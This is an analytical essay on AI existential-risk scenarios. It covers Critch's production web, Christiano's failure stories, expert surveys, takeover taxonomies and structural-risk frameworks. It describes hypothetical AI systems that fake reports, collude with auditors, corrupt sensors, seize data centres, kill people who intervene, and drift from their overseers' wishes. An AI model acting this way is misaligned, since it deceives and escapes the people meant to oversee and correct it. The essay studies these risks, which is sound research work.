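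Critch thinks a robust process probably has a *control loop*, feedback that corrects departures from its course. In the production web, this loop is competition. A company that keeps its human managers is slower and loses business until it automates or shrinks. Competition has this effect whether companies automate management or engineering first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose their customers to something faster.

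Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but others could take their place and the group would still end up at the same restaurant. Critch doesn't name a control loop here, though an obvious candidate is the walkers' desire to eat together. The group is robust to one person wandering off, but not to news that the restaurant has closed, which would make everyone turn around.

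Critch suggests that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay behind. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little if its competitors carry on, and it might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments under the name tkgilbert, argued that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain these outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms. He would look at whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators. He thought the most likely route to disaster was a market failure that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

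Critch doesn't consider all such processes bad. He endorses a proposal for companies to compete at providing AI regulation, which could keep protecting society whichever companies took part. He also thinks individual systems still need attention. Humanity's destruction could be described as the result of many agents' contributions, which suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, or as the result of competitive pressure that gradually excluded people, which suggests reducing that pressure. Critch compares the two accounts to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the body.

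### Flash wars and flash economies

The definition fits Critch's *flash war* less well. Two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. Depending on the variant, the system either retaliates automatically or alerts people who have public instructions to retaliate. A detection system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

The process is agent-agnostic, since it makes no difference whether a machine or an obedient officer launches the weapons. It is less obviously robust, because competition constantly pushes companies towards automation, while nothing comparable pushes the two countries towards a malfunction. The stand-off is robust, though, because a country that withdrew its threat would feel exposed and have reason to restore it. This control loop preserves the danger, and an accident can then start the war. Critch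 accepts that the flash war is also an accident, which better detectors would make less likely. But the accident is fatal only because each side deters threats with threats, a background condition that he says others might call a structural risk.

He notes that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, but could still kill everyone if both sides kept reluctantly building deadlier robots.

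The fourth version of the production web is a "flash economy". A company releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that find business deals and carry them out through automatic contracts. Five DAOs exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because they run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to make deals. They win public support by giving away houses, at first 10,000 a day. In the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and resources run out as before. Critch likes fast stories partly because machines make most of the decisions, so computer scientists can specify what happens in technical terms.

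### What competition removes

An invented example separates two things that happen together in the production web. Take two groups of firms of equal size. People supervise the first group, which grows 5% a year because important decisions have to wait for them. The second group is fully automated and grows 8% a year. After *t* years, the supervised firms' share of the economy is

S(t) = 1.05ᵗ / (1.05ᵗ + 1.08ᵗ)

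After 50 years, the supervised firms are 11.5 times their original size and the automated ones 46.9 times, so the supervised firms' share of the economy has fallen from 50% to about 20%. After a century it is below 6%, even though every supervised firm has grown and none has had to close.

Suppose the automated firms pay all their profits to human owners, who can reinvest some of the money in the firms' growth. If supervised and unsupervised firms earn profits in proportion to their size, about 80% of the owners' profits come from unsupervised firms after 50 years. Competition has removed most of the supervision, but the owners still receive all the profits. People who own nothing would depend on taxes or charity, which is a serious problem but a different one from extinction. The production web would follow only if something else stopped the proceeds from reaching people.

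### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Christiano raised this problem in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that an aligned firm would automate as fully as its competitors, join the same trade network, produce as efficiently, and use its gains for its shareholders. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. Christiano asked which decisions an aligned chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting people, and why it wouldn't explain the danger to the board. He concluded that the production web requires a failure of intent alignment. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy read the stories the same way.

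Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He warned against treating numbers close to 1 as if they were 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The analogy assumes that small errors in alignment compound. They won't if well-aligned systems tend to correct their own errors, but Critch doubted that this tendency was strong enough to rely on.

He also described how a board might lose control of an automated chief executive. At first the board meets with the executive regularly to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch blamed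 the outcome on this failure to agree, which aligning each executive better with its own board would not fix.

Christiano considered this executive plainly misaligned. It keeps the board happy in the short run while drifting away from what the board really wants, which he saw as a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. His argument is the stronger one if intent alignment means trying to do what the operator wants. The order to hurry explains why the executive stops consulting the board, but not why an executive that is trying to serve the board members would let their drinking water run out.

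One commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work checking takes. If a small team can do a check in a couple of days, a system that needs checks looks only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame when companies drop them. If checking takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, the system itself looks more at fault.

### How much it costs to serve people

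Critch could still be right if firms that serve people grow more slowly than firms that don't, but much depends on the size of the gap. In the growth example, if serving people reduces a firm's growth from 8% to 7.9% a year, such firms still have 49% of the economy after 50 years. If it reduces growth to 5%, they have 20%.

Christiano expected the cost to be tiny. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, and estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third. He added that taxes already transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

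Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a real advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency grows up inside one of them and makes it more productive. The other culture copies the subculture to keep up. The two subcultures then cooperate with each other better than the wider cultures do, because it is easier to agree on producing more than on what makes a good human life.

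Christiano asked for a concrete case of this cooperation. He argued that American widget makers who freely shared their methods with Chinese ones would lose out to American firms that sold theirs, so competition should select against sharing. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But aligned firms could also make this kind of ordinary self-interested trade, so the example doesn't show why production-minded firms in particular would win.

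Carl Shulman objected that governments would step in. He argued that a few major powers control most of the relevant industry, and that they regulate companies for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought most of the danger would disappear if each system were reasonably well aligned with its user. Another commenter replied by describing a flash war in which every AI is loyal but bad at bargaining. The AIs sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and their leaders trust them because the AIs have done well at other tasks. Shulman thought it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to incompetent systems, since an AI powerful enough to get that job should be able to forecast the risk.

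In the same discussion, Critch gave a probability of at least 10% that cultures would race to the bottom this century until people died out against their will. He put the probability of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. By October 2024 he was much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave a 44% probability of extinction through a gradually automated, self-sustaining economy, with the decisive period between 2030 and 2040. He said this was 80% of his probability of extinction through such an economy in any period, which implies a total of 55%.

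His explanation had changed too. In the healthtech post he expects extinction because an increasingly powerful part of humanity will be "okay with that". This partly answers Christiano, because an AI system can be perfectly aligned with an owner who doesn't mind if humanity ends. Critch had made a similar point in 2021 about his efficiency-minded subculture. But if this is the mechanism, the danger comes mainly from what some powerful people want, and the story depends on evidence that there are enough of them and that they could prevail over everyone else. Critch responded by working in health care, which he hopes will remain a large industry with a commercial interest in keeping people alive.

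### Christiano's version of the story

In April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he considered similar in many ways to Critch's story. It also describes a booming automated economy that people no longer understand, but each machine in it is misaligned. *Outer alignment* means that the objective used in training captures what people want. The machines in this story correctly learn their training objective, which is to produce results that people will later judge to be good.

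The early failures are small. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as communications from the city look fine. People respond sensibly by penalising fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and adding cameras and other sensors. The machines learn to avoid anything that people would eventually detect.

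These repairs work for a long time, and people are richer, healthier and happier by every measure they have. But machines build the new sensors, enforce the rules and investigate complaints. Depending on their training, AI watchdogs either always find something frightening or never do, so people stop listening to any of them. A country could still shut everything down, but it would become militarily irrelevant if its rivals didn't do the same.

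Finally the machines find a way to make the reports look good forever. They corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano stressed in the comments that the story contains no machine that tries to help people but fails because of how it interacts with the others.

He didn't offer this as his most likely future. He assumed harder alignment, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, and placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also assumed about three years between a "kind-of-weird world" and an unrecognisable one, though his own guess was anywhere from three to thirty. A slower change would make the story much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

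Rohin Shah thought the two stories were quite similar, with Critch stressing the failure to coordinate and Christiano the failure of intent alignment. He argued that neither story would be very plausible if people largely fixed either failure, and Critch agreed.

### What each side would have to show

To show that the production web doesn't depend on misaligned AI, Critch would need a case in which every firm's systems try to do what its owners want, the owners want to live, and competition still deprives them of what they need. He would have to identify an advantage that would let firms that neglect people win before governments react. His account of boards that give up their meetings describes a plausible way to lose supervision, but it doesn't provide such a case.

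Christiano would have to show that aligned firms can keep up with the others. That requires alignment methods that cost little and still work when nobody has time to check the results. Shulman's argument also depends on leaders acting on their advisers' warnings while they still can. If alignment is slow or expensive, competition will affect how much of it companies use, so Critch's process will matter even though the disaster also involves misaligned systems.

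Both sides assume the most efficient firms win fairly quickly. One commenter doubted this, because large companies can survive for a long time without being efficient and customers may turn against automation.

### Automation at Google in 2026

The engineering-first version starts with software that writes code from ordinary instructions, a step some companies have largely taken. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google had earlier put the share at about 25% and later above 30%, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. These are all Google's own figures, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar,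 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

By October Pichai was calling the 75% figure "meaningless", because AI influenced every part of the code that Google touched. But he also described AI agents as working alongside researchers and said Google was far from fully self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Most of the researchers interviewed for a Gladstone AI report that month, however, thought self-improving AI would emerge within three to twelve months.

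People at Google still approve the code that AI generates. For Critch's argument, this approval matters more than who or what writes the code, because it is the nearest equivalent to his board meetings. Pichai said that engineers submitted 30% more code changes in the four weeks after Google introduced its Argon system. If total review time stayed the same, each change would have received about 23% less time.

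Google also reversed a third fewer changes than before. The code may have improved, as Pichai believes, but reversals would also fall if reviewers missed more mistakes. Mint cautions that the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last. Four weeks of data from one company are also too little to show whether competition is eroding the approval step. Even if it is, a production web would also need automated firms that can run mines, power stations and building sites without people, and figures on code provide very little evidence about such firms.

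## How the stories were turned into scenario types in 2021

By mid-2020, researchers had several competing stories about how AI could lead to catastrophe, most of them only in blog posts, and it was unclear which ones experts found most plausible. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed experts to find out, and reported the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). To fit each story into a questionnaire, they cut it down to a sentence or two and set limits on what counted. Both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like* became answer options, alongside the older takeover story.

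### The survey

In August 2020, 135 researchers in AI safety and governance received an online survey, and 75 replied (56%). The researchers worked independently or at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so most had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI. The survey team had first revised the questions in about ten "walkthroughs", according to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*.

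Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability of each scenario:

| Option | What happens | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value | 16% |
| Part II of *What failure looks like* | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically; humans die out or permanently lose *all* influence over the future | 16% |
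| Part I of *What failure looks like* | AIs pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose *some* influence; cases where either scenario above also occurs don't count | 18% |
| War | Humans fight a war that causes a catastrophe, which would not have happened without developments in AI | 15–18% |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI; wars of the kind above don't count | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

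These are conditional probabilities, so they don't show how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and assigns 18% of that to Part I, gives a Part I catastrophe a 1.8% chance. Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, described its overall estimates in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, but answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

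The condition was unclear. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of the survey post noticed that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. The survey team had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions should have said so. One respondent remembered being unsure whether they counted. Such a war would belong under "other", because developments in AI would not have caused it.

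### Similar averages, different opinions

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Few individual researchers thought the five were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. For every option, at least one person gave 70% or more. Nearly everyone (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three.

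An invented example shows how medians can hide this. Three people rate three scenarios. Each gives 70% to a different one, 10% to each of the other two, and 10% to "other". The median for every scenario is 10%, although nobody thinks the three are equally likely. Each person gives the three scenarios a total of 90%, but the medians add up to only 30%. Similarly, the median survey respondent gave "Superintelligence", Part I and Part II a combined 50%, well above the sum of the three medians.

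Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also measured how much respondents' answers varied. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the option. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and the range was about twice as wide for some other options.

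In the comments on the survey post, Clarke reported only weak correlations between people's answers for different scenarios, so the field doesn't seem to have divided into a few schools, each with its own list of worries. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while people in technical work were somewhat more worried about failures to make AI pursue the right goals. The differences were small, roughly 15% against 10%.

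Respondents reported low confidence in their own estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

Still, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the older story, "Superintelligence", since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt a fast takeoff, or decided that some other catastrophe would come first. Alexander was surprised that war and misuse didn't rank higher, since people could do terrible things with AI before anyone builds a superintelligence.

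### How the wording affects Part I

Part I had the highest mean of the named scenarios, but two choices in its wording affect the number.

The exclusion lowers the survey's estimate for Part I, because it leaves out cases where Part I leads to the takeover that Christiano thought might soon follow. Suppose there are 100 equally likely catastrophes, and in 40 of them AIs that pursue easily measured goals erode human control. In 25 of those 40, influence-seeking systems then take over. The survey counts these 25 under Part II, which leaves 15 for Part I. A respondent could therefore answer 15% while believing that the pursuit of easily measured goals contributes to 40% of catastrophes.

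The word "some" in the description of Part I probably raises its number, because a much milder outcome can satisfy it than Part II, which requires the loss of all influence. The condition that an existential catastrophe has occurred should rule out the mildest cases, since such a catastrophe is drastic by definition. But a respondent who read the option on its own could include a future in which people still make most of the important decisions. The difference in wording also leaves a gap, since a world where influence-seeking AIs permanently take most but not all human influence doesn't fit Part II as written.

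The published results don't show which effect was larger, so the difference between 18% and 16% is not evidence that Part I is the more likely route.

Other options overlap too. Part I excludes only the two other AI scenarios, so a war caused by bad proxies could count under both Part I and war. The survey team named overlap as one of the design's main limitations. The means in the table also add up to slightly more than 100%. This is probably because the team told people not to rate scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means may come from different groups of respondents.

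These problems matter when people use the numbers to set priorities. One reader of the survey post matched each scenario to a field of research and calculated that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted the calculation because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlap, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. For instance, better cooperation might make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

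### The missing production web

The survey had no option for a catastrophe caused by automated companies. Its designers chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions, and Critch didn't publish his post on the production web until 31 March 2021, seven months after the fieldwork. The timing mostly explains the omission, but Critch and Krueger had already described a self-sustaining machine economy in ARCHES in 2020. That version was evidently not yet prominent enough to be included.

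A respondent who worried about such an economy could have chosen "other", or perhaps Part I. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these scenarios had no public write-up. By the time the results came out in June 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett could point to Critch's post and Christiano's second story as signs that more scenarios were worth exploring.

### Seven stories, three variables

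Three months later the production web did get a place in a classification. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven stories in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. They drew partly on Kaj Sotala's earlier work, and like him they described each scenario by its position on several variables. Three were enough to tell the stories apart:

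- **Speed.** Do AI capabilities jump suddenly, far faster than past progress would suggest?
- **Polarity.** Does one AI system take over, or do many?
- **Alignment.** What goals do the systems pursue, and how did they get them? An outer alignment failure comes from a bad training objective, whereas in an *inner* alignment failure the system learns some objective other than the one used in training.

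| Scenario | Speed | Systems that take over | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the survey's "Superintelligence") | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Slow | Many | Inner |
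| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

In the last scenario, which comes from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, many AI systems spread through the economy until one buys more computing hardware, invests in improving itself and pulls so far ahead that it can defeat everyone else.

Three of the stories have identical rows in the table, and Clarke and Martin distinguish them by their degree of outer alignment. In Part I, the training objective draws on such rich feedback and so many measurements that the world keeps looking fairly good to people even as they lose control. In Christiano's second story, the measurements are easier to manipulate. In the production web, the objective is even cruder. It is something like maximum output and doesn't include human approval.

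Clarke and Martin derive several predictions from this order. The worse the objective, the sooner people pass the point of no return, and the more small accidents they see beforehand. Worse objectives also require stronger competition to explain why people keep deploying the systems despite those accidents. In Part I, the AIs may have an even chance of leaving some people alone, whereas extinction is the only likely outcome of the production web. These predictions come from reasoning about stories, and Clarke and Martin warn that they might have misread other people's scenarios.

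Clarke and Martin also estimated how much of the survey's probability their seven scenarios covered. The survey's three AI takeover scenarios had together received 49% on average, and "other" had received 25%. At least a few of the "other" answers were variations on those three scenarios, so the seven had to cover somewhat more than half of the total. They could cover at most 74%, if every "other" answer fitted, but Clarke and Martin thought the true figure was nearer to half. The estimate doesn't include a separate probability for the production web, because no respondent had given it one.

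### One fast and one slow scenario compared

In a second post they looked at what each story requires of people, of AI systems and of the alignment problem. Brain in a box and Part I differ on nearly every point:

| | Brain in a box | Part I |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sudden jump | Gradual progress |
| Systems that take over | One | Many |
| Alignment failure | Outer or inner | Outer |
| Mistakes people must make | They build one dangerous system, and release it or let it escape | They automate much of the economy and respond too weakly to warning signs |
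| Competitive pressure | Hardly matters after release | Strong enough to keep people deploying AI for years |
| Capability AI needs for a takeover | Enough to defeat everyone, starting from almost nothing | Practically none, since people hand over power |
| Effect of small repairs | None, because there is no time to make them | They work for a while and then stop working |
| Point of no return | The system's rapid self-improvement | No single moment |

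Neither story is simply more cautious than the other. Brain in a box depends on an extraordinary leap in technology. Part I doesn't need that leap, but it requires many people to keep making the same mistake for years while they could still stop.

How plausible that is depends on which historical comparison fits. If dangerous AI is like nuclear weapons, people may hold back once they understand what it could do. If it is like fossil fuels, they may keep using it long after the first good evidence of harm, because they benefit immediately and other people suffer much of the damage. The fossil-fuel comparison seems closer to Part I, where the harm is slow and ambiguous.

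The row on repairs led to the conclusion that the most dangerous case is one in which small repairs work on weak systems but fail on stronger ones. The early successes give people confidence, so they hand over more decisions before the same methods stop working. There is no catastrophe if small repairs always work, and if they never work, repeated early accidents may alarm people enough to stop.

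Sorting the stories let people compare their assumptions and argue about competition, or how far failures could be repaired, without first accepting a whole story. It also helped generate new scenarios. In one, "automated war", AI systems generally pursue their operators' goals but commit to destructive wars because they misjudge one another and their own chances of winning. None of the seven original scenarios had centred on that kind of failure between systems.

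### What the categories left out

The production web lost the most when the stories were turned into types. The table follows Christiano's reading of the story by making alignment one of the three defining variables and putting competition, which Critch had stressed, on a secondary list. It also places the production web and the flash economy under different speeds, although Critch had told them as versions of one story to show that such differences barely affect the outcome.

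Separate rows also hide how one scenario can turn into another. Part I can prepare the way for Part II, and Kokotajlo's scenario begins like Christiano's and ends much like brain in a box. Joseph Carlsmith made a related correction in the comments. Clarke and Martin had linked his report on power-seeking AI to Part II, but he had meant his analysis to apply to basically all scenarios in which misaligned systems' power-seeking leads to catastrophe.

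Another commenter thought the boundary with good outcomes was just as unclear, since the flash economy differs only by degree from a future where people and AIs trade peacefully. The reply was that people will probably either keep control or go on losing it, with few stable outcomes in between. This forecast may be right, but the table doesn't provide evidence for it.

Clarke soon became dissatisfied with the categories. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) proposed another scheme, which includes misaligned power-seeking as a source of risk, but Clarke didn't consider this version decisive either.

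### Later surveys

The estimates record what 75 people believed in August 2020, and later surveys have done little to update them. Bensinger (2021), in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, described a survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, 44 of whom replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%, but that figure covers many scenarios at once.

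The research group AI Impacts has surveyed many more AI researchers, but Clarke noted in 2022 that its surveys didn't ask about catastrophe scenarios in detail. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in a later AI Impacts survey because it raised human extinction without specifying a mechanism, he complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who led the research, answered that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern. In February 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* still listed the scenarios that experts find most plausible as a topic lacking data.

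## Structural and multi-agent risk as headings in risk frameworks

Clarke and Martin treated competition as secondary, but a category of risk that starts from competition already existed. In February 2019, a month before Christiano published *What failure looks like*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI proposed a "structural perspective" on AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Over the next six years, structural or multi-agent risk became a heading in several risk frameworks (organised lists of dangers meant to guide research or policy).

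### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Accidents happen when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also consider *structural risk*, which comes from actors' incentives and their relations with each other.

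Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking railway timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute this account, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran properly and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural risks by asking what would happen if one actor behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user reduces misuse, and a more careful engineer may prevent an accident. A risk is structural if it stays roughly the same no matter which single actor changes their behavior. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

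AI and the structure around it influence each other. If AI improves sensors and data processing enough for one state to track its rival's missile submarines, the rival may fear losing its weapons and have reason to fire first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The structure can also change how people build AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

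Critch's production web, in which companies automate because their rivals do, fits this description well. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, published later, equates one version of the idea with what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process.

### A false alarm between two nuclear powers

A war that begins with a false alarm is harder to classify. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the report was wrong and did not pass the warning on. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that a Soviet counterstrike would probably have followed if he had, and that an AI system in his place might have triggered one.

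Such a war looks like an accident. A detector malfunctions, and one person who behaves differently can prevent the disaster. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk and not about a single event, and some made-up numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose two states deter each other, and each has a 1% chance every year of a false alarm that starts a war. The chance of war within 50 years is

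1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If one state makes its warning system perfect, the risk is still just under 40%, because the other can start the war by mistake. If both states employ officers who catch nine false alarms in ten, the risk falls to about 10%. One state acting alone can therefore reduce the risk, but by much less than the two can together. With ten such states, one perfect warning system would lower the risk only from 99.3% to 98.9%. A risk can thus be more or less structural, depending partly on how many actors could each cause the disaster.

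The structure also explains why a state might not leave the decision to an officer like Petrov. A state that waits for an officer's judgement retaliates later, and its rival may conclude that a surprise attack could succeed. Each state might prefer that both wait, but neither wants to be the only one that does. As in Critch's flash war, the disaster has both an accidental cause, the malfunction, and a structural one, the stand-off. This is compatible with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view, because they offered structure as an additional way of looking at risks, but it is harder to fit into a framework that puts each disaster under one heading.

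### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to build a list that leaves nothing out. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, and TASRA stands for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI. The list takes the form of a decision tree. It begins with any harm that AI causes to a whole society and sorts it by a series of yes-or-no questions into six types:

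1. **Diffusion of responsibility.** No unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology.
2. **Bigger than expected.** The creators did not expect a major effect on society.
3. **Worse than expected.** They expected a major effect but not a substantial risk.
4. **Willful indifference.** They anticipated harm as a side effect and accepted it.
5. **Criminal weaponization.** Someone other than a state intended the harm.
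6. **State weaponization.** A state intended it.

Each question can be answered for any harm that reaches it, so every harm falls under one of the types. Critch and Russell admit that completeness alone proves little, since sorting disasters by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their list is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests what to do about them.

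TASRA argues that Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix was incomplete because it presumed that the creators of an AI system share one intention. When many companies build interacting systems for different purposes, they may have no shared intention to examine. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes TASRA as sorting risks by whether anyone intended harm. That description fits TASRA's later questions but omits its first, which asks about accountability and provides a category for harms from these interacting systems.

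Critch and Russell include the production web under diffusion of responsibility, with two notable changes. The companies' systems now learn their objectives by imitating human business leaders, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is also less certain. At best, people shut the web down and then face decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the point that automated processes can do harm when nobody in particular is responsible. Their reference list does not include Critch's 2021 post or Christiano's 2019 post.

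A smaller story under the same heading shows how such a process could begin. Scientists release a program that predicts facts about people from public data, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of these applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and each arrest strengthens the next prediction. Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way.

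Christiano's easily measured goals have no heading in the tree. The closest story is about a company whose software mediates between governments and learns to maximise how much they use it. The software settles small disputes but makes the governments' agreements increasingly complicated. Eventually the governments depend on it, trade declines and wars become more frequent. The story has both the bad proxy and the dependence of Part I, but it belongs under "worse than expected" because one company created the software. The tree's question about accountability therefore separates two stories that Clarke and Martin had placed close together.

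### Competition and enfeeblement

Hendrycks and his coauthors, all at the Center for AI Safety, wrote their overview for a wide audience. Its four main headings are malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They describe the causes of these risks as intentional, "environmental/structural", accidental and internal, which closely match Yampolskiy's "on purpose", "environment", "by mistake" and "independently". But Yampolskiy's matrix listed a cosmic ray and a signal from extraterrestrials under "environment", while the overview uses the category for competitive pressure on states and companies.

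The heading on races covers military and corporate competition. Leaders who believe they have a 99% chance of losing a war unless they automate their weapons may accept a 10% chance of losing control of those weapons, even if losing control could lead to extinction. If leaders on both sides reason this way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%. Companies face a milder version of the same choice when their rivals automate or cut back on safety.

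Hendrycks and colleagues then treat competition as a form of natural selection, drawing on an earlier paper, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". Selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their characteristics, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many different systems and build new ones on the most successful. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to favour "selfish" traits, meaning any that expand AI's influence at people's expense, even if the system has no concept of a person. This resembles Christiano's account of influence-seeking, except that more of the selection happens in the market. The definition is broad enough to include a power loom that put weavers out of work, so evidence that AI replaces workers is not evidence that AI systems seek influence.

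*Enfeeblement*, the loss of human skills and control through growing reliance on AI, appears at a much lower level. It gets a paragraph in a subsection on the automated economy, within a section on the corporate race, under the heading on races. The paragraph describes much the same dependence that Clarke had listed among the reasons people might never regain control in Part I.

Enfeeblement's low place among the headings doesn't necessarily mean that Hendrycks and colleagues consider it unlikely. They think that a failure to stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and their discussion of evolution ends with a story in which an automated economy leaves people helpless. But the headings present enfeeblement as a consequence of competition. A reader could conclude that ending the races would prevent it, although people might also give up skills simply because AI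 is convenient. Bad proxies and power-seeking appear under rogue AIs, so the ideas in Christiano's story are again split between headings.

### Named and set aside at Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, had commented on both Christiano's and Critch's stories. The plan distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, where the user wants to do harm; misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions; mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing it; and structural risks. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

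This definition resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, but it leads to a different result for the false alarm. A better detector would have prevented that particular war, so the war is not structural in DeepMind's sense, even if the general level of danger would have stayed high. A developer who used the definition to review incidents one at a time could therefore find a faulty part in each and never record a structural risk.

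A footnote makes the link to the earlier stories explicit, though briefly. It mentions "multi-multi alignment", Critch and Krueger's 2020 term for the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people. According to the footnote, most harms from a failure of multi-multi alignment would be primarily structural risks.

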